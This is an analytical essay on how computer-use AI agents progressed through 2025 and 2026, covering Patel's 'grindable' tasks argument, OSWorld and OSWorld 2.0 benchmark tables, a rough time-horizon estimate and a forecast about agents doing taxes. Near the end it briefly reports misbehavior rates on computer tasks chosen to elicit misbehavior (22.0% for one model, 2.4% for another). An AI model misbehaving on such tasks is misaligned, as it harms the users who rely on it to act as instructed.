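On 26 June 2026, in the essay with the footnote about video, Patel asked why progress on computer use had been "so slow". He found this odd because success is easy to verify, for example by checking whether an order went through. He listed scarce multimodal data and the cost of video as causes, but he thought people underrated another, the need for tasks to be what he called grindable as well as verifiable. A task is grindable if many agents can attempt it at once in identical copies of the environment that always respond in the same way.

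Programming tasks are grindable, meaning that a developer can give a thousand agents their own copies of a code repository with the same missing feature and reinforce whatever works. Developers can't do this with Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Clones of Slack and Gmail would solve the problem, but Patel considered them too laborious to build in large numbers. He expected computer use to make "a ton of progress" once AIs could write highly faithful clones themselves, and he wrote that it "may soon be solved".

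In 2025 Patel doubted that models would soon be practising on interfaces they had built themselves, but a year later he expected that to be the solution. A missing corpus would be hard to fix, since nobody can go back and record twenty years of office work. Building the missing clones is a programming job, and programming is what models are best at. Progress could then come in a burst when the clones arrive, and the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would be a poor guide to when that happens.

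Both accounts assume that models need vast amounts of practice or data to learn anything. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that models are a millionth as sample-efficient in training as a person. A model that learned as efficiently as a human would not need a corpus or a thousand copies of a shop. This need for practice or data is why he could be optimistic about computer use and remain doubtful about AGI, since nobody can build a replayable copy of an election or a court case.

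METR's 2025 estimates put computer use behind other fields but improving about as fast, whereas Patel's question also assumes that progress was slow. A missing corpus of training data could explain a late start. If agents had been unable to practise, the gap would probably have kept widening.

Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing how well agents use different programs. If scarce data matters most, agents should do best with software that appears in many tutorials, whether or not developers can copy it. If grindability matters most, they should do best with software that developers can run on their own machines, such as GIMP, and worst on live services such as Amazon. Standard Intelligence reports running more than a million attempts an hour on 80,000 virtual computers, which it can duplicate mid-task, so much desktop software is already as grindable as code.

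That is evidence against grindability being the whole explanation. OSWorld also runs on virtual machines that can be reset, yet in early 2025 agents' time horizons there were far shorter than in programming. Douglas would answer that labs had not yet bothered to give agents much practice. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on more recordings and another copy in more clones, at equal cost, and then test both on live websites that neither had seen. If AIs learn to build faithful clones cheaply but computer use stays well behind programming, Patel's first explanation will look better than his second.

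## How far have computer-use agents come since June 2025?

In July 2025 the best agent completed about half of a set of short computer tasks. A year later the best one completed 90%, which is more than people manage. But agents finish only about a third of tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, so the Anthropic researchers' forecast that an agent would be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026 will probably be wrong.

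### Short tasks

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld*, the OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the code editor VS Code. When the agent stops, a program inspects the result and scores it. People complete 72.4% of the tasks, according to Future Humanism (2026), a blog on AI, so an agent that only matched them would fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

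Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for the corrected version of the test. The table gives the main steps in the record.

| Date | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | 53.1% | GTA1 with OpenAI's o3 |
| 4 October 2025 | 69.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts per task |
| 11 December 2025 | 72.6% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task |
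| 25 February 2026 | 74.5% | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | 80.4% | Holo3 |
| 21 May 2026 | 83.6% | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 25 July 2026 | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent |

Agent S3 became the first agent to pass the human score on 11 December 2025, but it did so by less than one task out of 369 and had ten attempts at each task. With one attempt and Opus 4.5, it averaged 66.0%. In February 2026, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent became the first to beat the human score with a single attempt. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. It scored 75%, and Future Humanism describes it as the first general-purpose model above the human level.

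Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, but other models had scored higher. R&D World (2026) lists 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5.

Douglas had expected agents to be reasonably robust by about May 2026. On short tasks they arguably were, since the best agent that month failed about one task in six. But he and Patel had also been talking about longer jobs, and OSWorld contains hardly any.

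### Jobs that take an hour or more

In June 2026 XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, and its collaborators published a harder test in *OSWorld 2.0*. It consists of 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. A tool call is a single request from the model to the computer, such as a click or a command. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the older test.

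The agent uses desktop programs and copies of 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat. In some workflows, a new message arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. In others, the records conflict or leave something out, and the agent has to ask a simulated user, a program that knows only the facts relevant to that task.

One workflow resembles a small part of Patel's tax job. The agent has to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned company portal, following instructions in a PDF. It has to read the amounts from messy receipts, trace the orders through Gmail and a bank account, and look up missing employee details in an earlier report. It also has to react to a new email and ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits the claim.

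A workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent fully completes a workflow if it passes all of them, and earns partial credit equal to the share it passes. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the workflows and earned 54.8% in partial credit. GPT-5.5 fully completed about 13%, using less than a fifth as many tokens.

Opus 4.8 earned full marks on 20.6% of the workflows, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest to reach 54.8% overall. In the typical failure, more than half of the work was missing or wrong. Patel asked for the whole job, although an accountant might find half-finished books useful.

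Clumsy clicking explained most failures in the OSWorld analysis that METR cited in 2025, but it no longer does. XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual actions well but lost track of the task. They dropped instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. At least for long jobs, this also counts against Steelman Labs' view that poor mouse control is what holds large models back.

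A bookkeeper has to avoid all of these mistakes. Even an agent that clicks accurately will get the tax return wrong if it has forgotten by October what the owner said about the car in March.

### What the newer scores measure

From August 2026, developers reported much higher scores on OSWorld 2.0, many between 62% and 73%. These scores include partial credit, so they should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%, not its 20.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, labels its result "offline set, partial score", where the offline set excludes workflows that need internet access. Epoch AI instead charts full completion.

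Steel, a company that maintains a public leaderboard, records both scores where developers have released them.

| System | Partial credit | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | The test's makers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The test's makers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
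| GPT-6 Astra (offline set) | 72.6% | – | OpenAI |
| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified test) | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |

The ranking depends on which score one uses. Sai has a higher partial-credit score than Muse Spark but completes fewer tasks. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so its 41.7% is not directly comparable with the other results. Steel treats Muse Spark's 32.0% as the best full-completion score.

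Different testers get similar results for the same model. Snorkel AI, which helped create the test, measured 62.7% partial credit for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had reported 62.6%. For Opus 5, Snorkel measured 68.3% and Anthropic reported 70.6%. It is harder to tell whether the checkpoints measure the right thing. For example, XLANG Lab describes a request for the shortest walking route. A checker that looked only at the stops along the way would also accept a driving route. The test's makers used both people and AI agents to search for such loopholes and for correct answers that the checkers rejected. AI models judge only about 12% of the total score, and programs check the rest.

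Speed and cost have become smaller obstacles. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simular says Sai costs $15.70 per task. Since Sai finishes 28% of tasks, a business would pay about $56 for each completed one, and would also need someone to check which tasks Sai had completed.

### A rough time horizon

METR's formula, which relates a model's chance of success to the length of a task, gives an idea of how much agents have improved. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld's tasks, which take a person about 2 minutes, and 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's workflows, which take about 96. If each test is treated as a single task of that length, the formula gives two equations:

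log(0.835 / 0.165) = β(log h − log 2)

log(0.206 / 0.794) = β(log h − log 96)

Solving them gives a time horizon, h, of about 17 minutes. The same calculation for Opus 5, which scored 83.4% and 31.4%, gives about 27 minutes.

The horizon for computer use rose from 1 to 2.5 minutes in March 2025 to 27 minutes by August 2026, so it doubled every three and a half to five months. That is close to the pace METR found for software tasks from 2024, and much faster than the seven months per doubling between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

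The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because it combines two tests with different scoring rules and assumes that a task's difficulty depends on its length. But XLANG Lab found that agents often failed at workflows that people considered easy. Even so, a horizon of 27 minutes is far short of a job that would take a competent manager a week.

### Newer models and whole projects

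Steel's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 does not include the leading models of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their results on other tests of office work suggest that agents are still improving quickly.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The jump is larger on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. OpenAI lists 31.4% for Fable 5.1, and Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2 two months later.

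The Remote Labor Index goes furthest beyond short exercises by testing agents on real freelance projects. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Vonk reports scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

That is a remarkable rise in thirteen months, but it is only indirect evidence about computer use. Clients care about the files they get back, and an agent can often produce those by writing code instead of clicking through a program. Doing a business's taxes involves more searching through other people's websites and more waiting for replies than these projects do. The index does show that agents can now carry some projects from the brief to an acceptable result, the part of Patel's test that OSWorld 2.0 found so rare.

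### The tax test

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included a computer-use demonstration called "Filling in a Form 1040". But Douglas had expected agents to manage tax forms well before anyone could trust them with the whole job of doing taxes, most of which comes before filling in the form.

In simulations, agents have done some of the earlier work. The expense-claim workflow requires an agent to collect receipts and match them against emails and bank records. XLANG Lab built its own copies of the websites partly because real ones change their layout and block bots. An agent looking for a year's receipts on real sites would face both problems and have to use many more sites.

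Chasing people by email is harder to simulate. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 answers when the agent asks a question, but a real supplier may need three reminders and then send the wrong invoice. The agent would have to keep track of several such conversations over days. Tests that last an hour or two provide little evidence of whether it could, and XLANG Lab found that full completion fell almost to zero on the longest workflows.

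Filing the return is mechanically similar to submitting an expense claim, but a mistake can cost the owner money or bring a letter from the IRS, so an agent that is right a third of the time is no use without an accountant to check it. GPT-6 Astra may be easier to trust than earlier models. It had a failure rate of 2.4% on computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misbehavior, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained it to ask questions when the answer could change the outcome, which addresses one of the weaknesses XLANG Lab found. That makes it a safer assistant, but the full-completion scores of comparable models suggest that it would still often leave the job unfinished or wrong.

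With less than four weeks left, the forecast Patel reported looks wrong because it predicted reliable agents. An agent may well produce a correct tax return for someone with one employer and a tidy inbox, but the best systems fail most workflows that take an hour or two, and a messy return takes longer than that.

Douglas's own predictions did better. He was right that agents would soon handle short tasks. His forecast for company expense reports is plausible for simple claims but too confident for claims like the workflow in OSWorld 2.0. His forecast for the whole tax job depended on a lab making the effort. OpenAI's demonstration suggests that it made at least a little effort, but not that it spent the person-month he had in mind.

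Labs seem to be taking on office work one field at a time, as Douglas expected. In October OpenAI announced a partnership with Ironclad, which makes contract management software, to turn contracting work into training tasks. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes the next goal as agents that understand a company's rules, carry out long workflows and check their own results. A tax agent would need all three abilities, and OpenAI was still treating them as research problems less than three months before the forecast's deadline.

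### Patel's change of mind

Patel's overall forecast is now far more aggressive than the one he was arguing against. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027.

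His reason is the automation of AI research, not a breakthrough in computer use. He cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic also reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

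AI's progress in mathematics convinced Patel that this could go much further. AI had gone from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. Patel argues that AI research suits such systems even better, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model and can find out by trying it. He thinks there are many good ideas nobody has yet had the patience to combine. His example comes from Douglas, who believes someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

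A reader who used AI at work replied that he was seeing nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel largely agreed about the present. He said AIs were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects AI to become good at ordinary jobs only after it is good at AI research, because AIs doing that research will then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

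Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure and building the data and practice environments to improve it. Computer use is a good example, since in June Patel had blamed its slow progress on the lack of faithful copies of websites. Patel answered that most improvements in training data have come from better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in anything else. They may well be able to copy a website without other expertise, but this is less obviously true of bookkeeping, where someone has to know whether the finished accounts are right.
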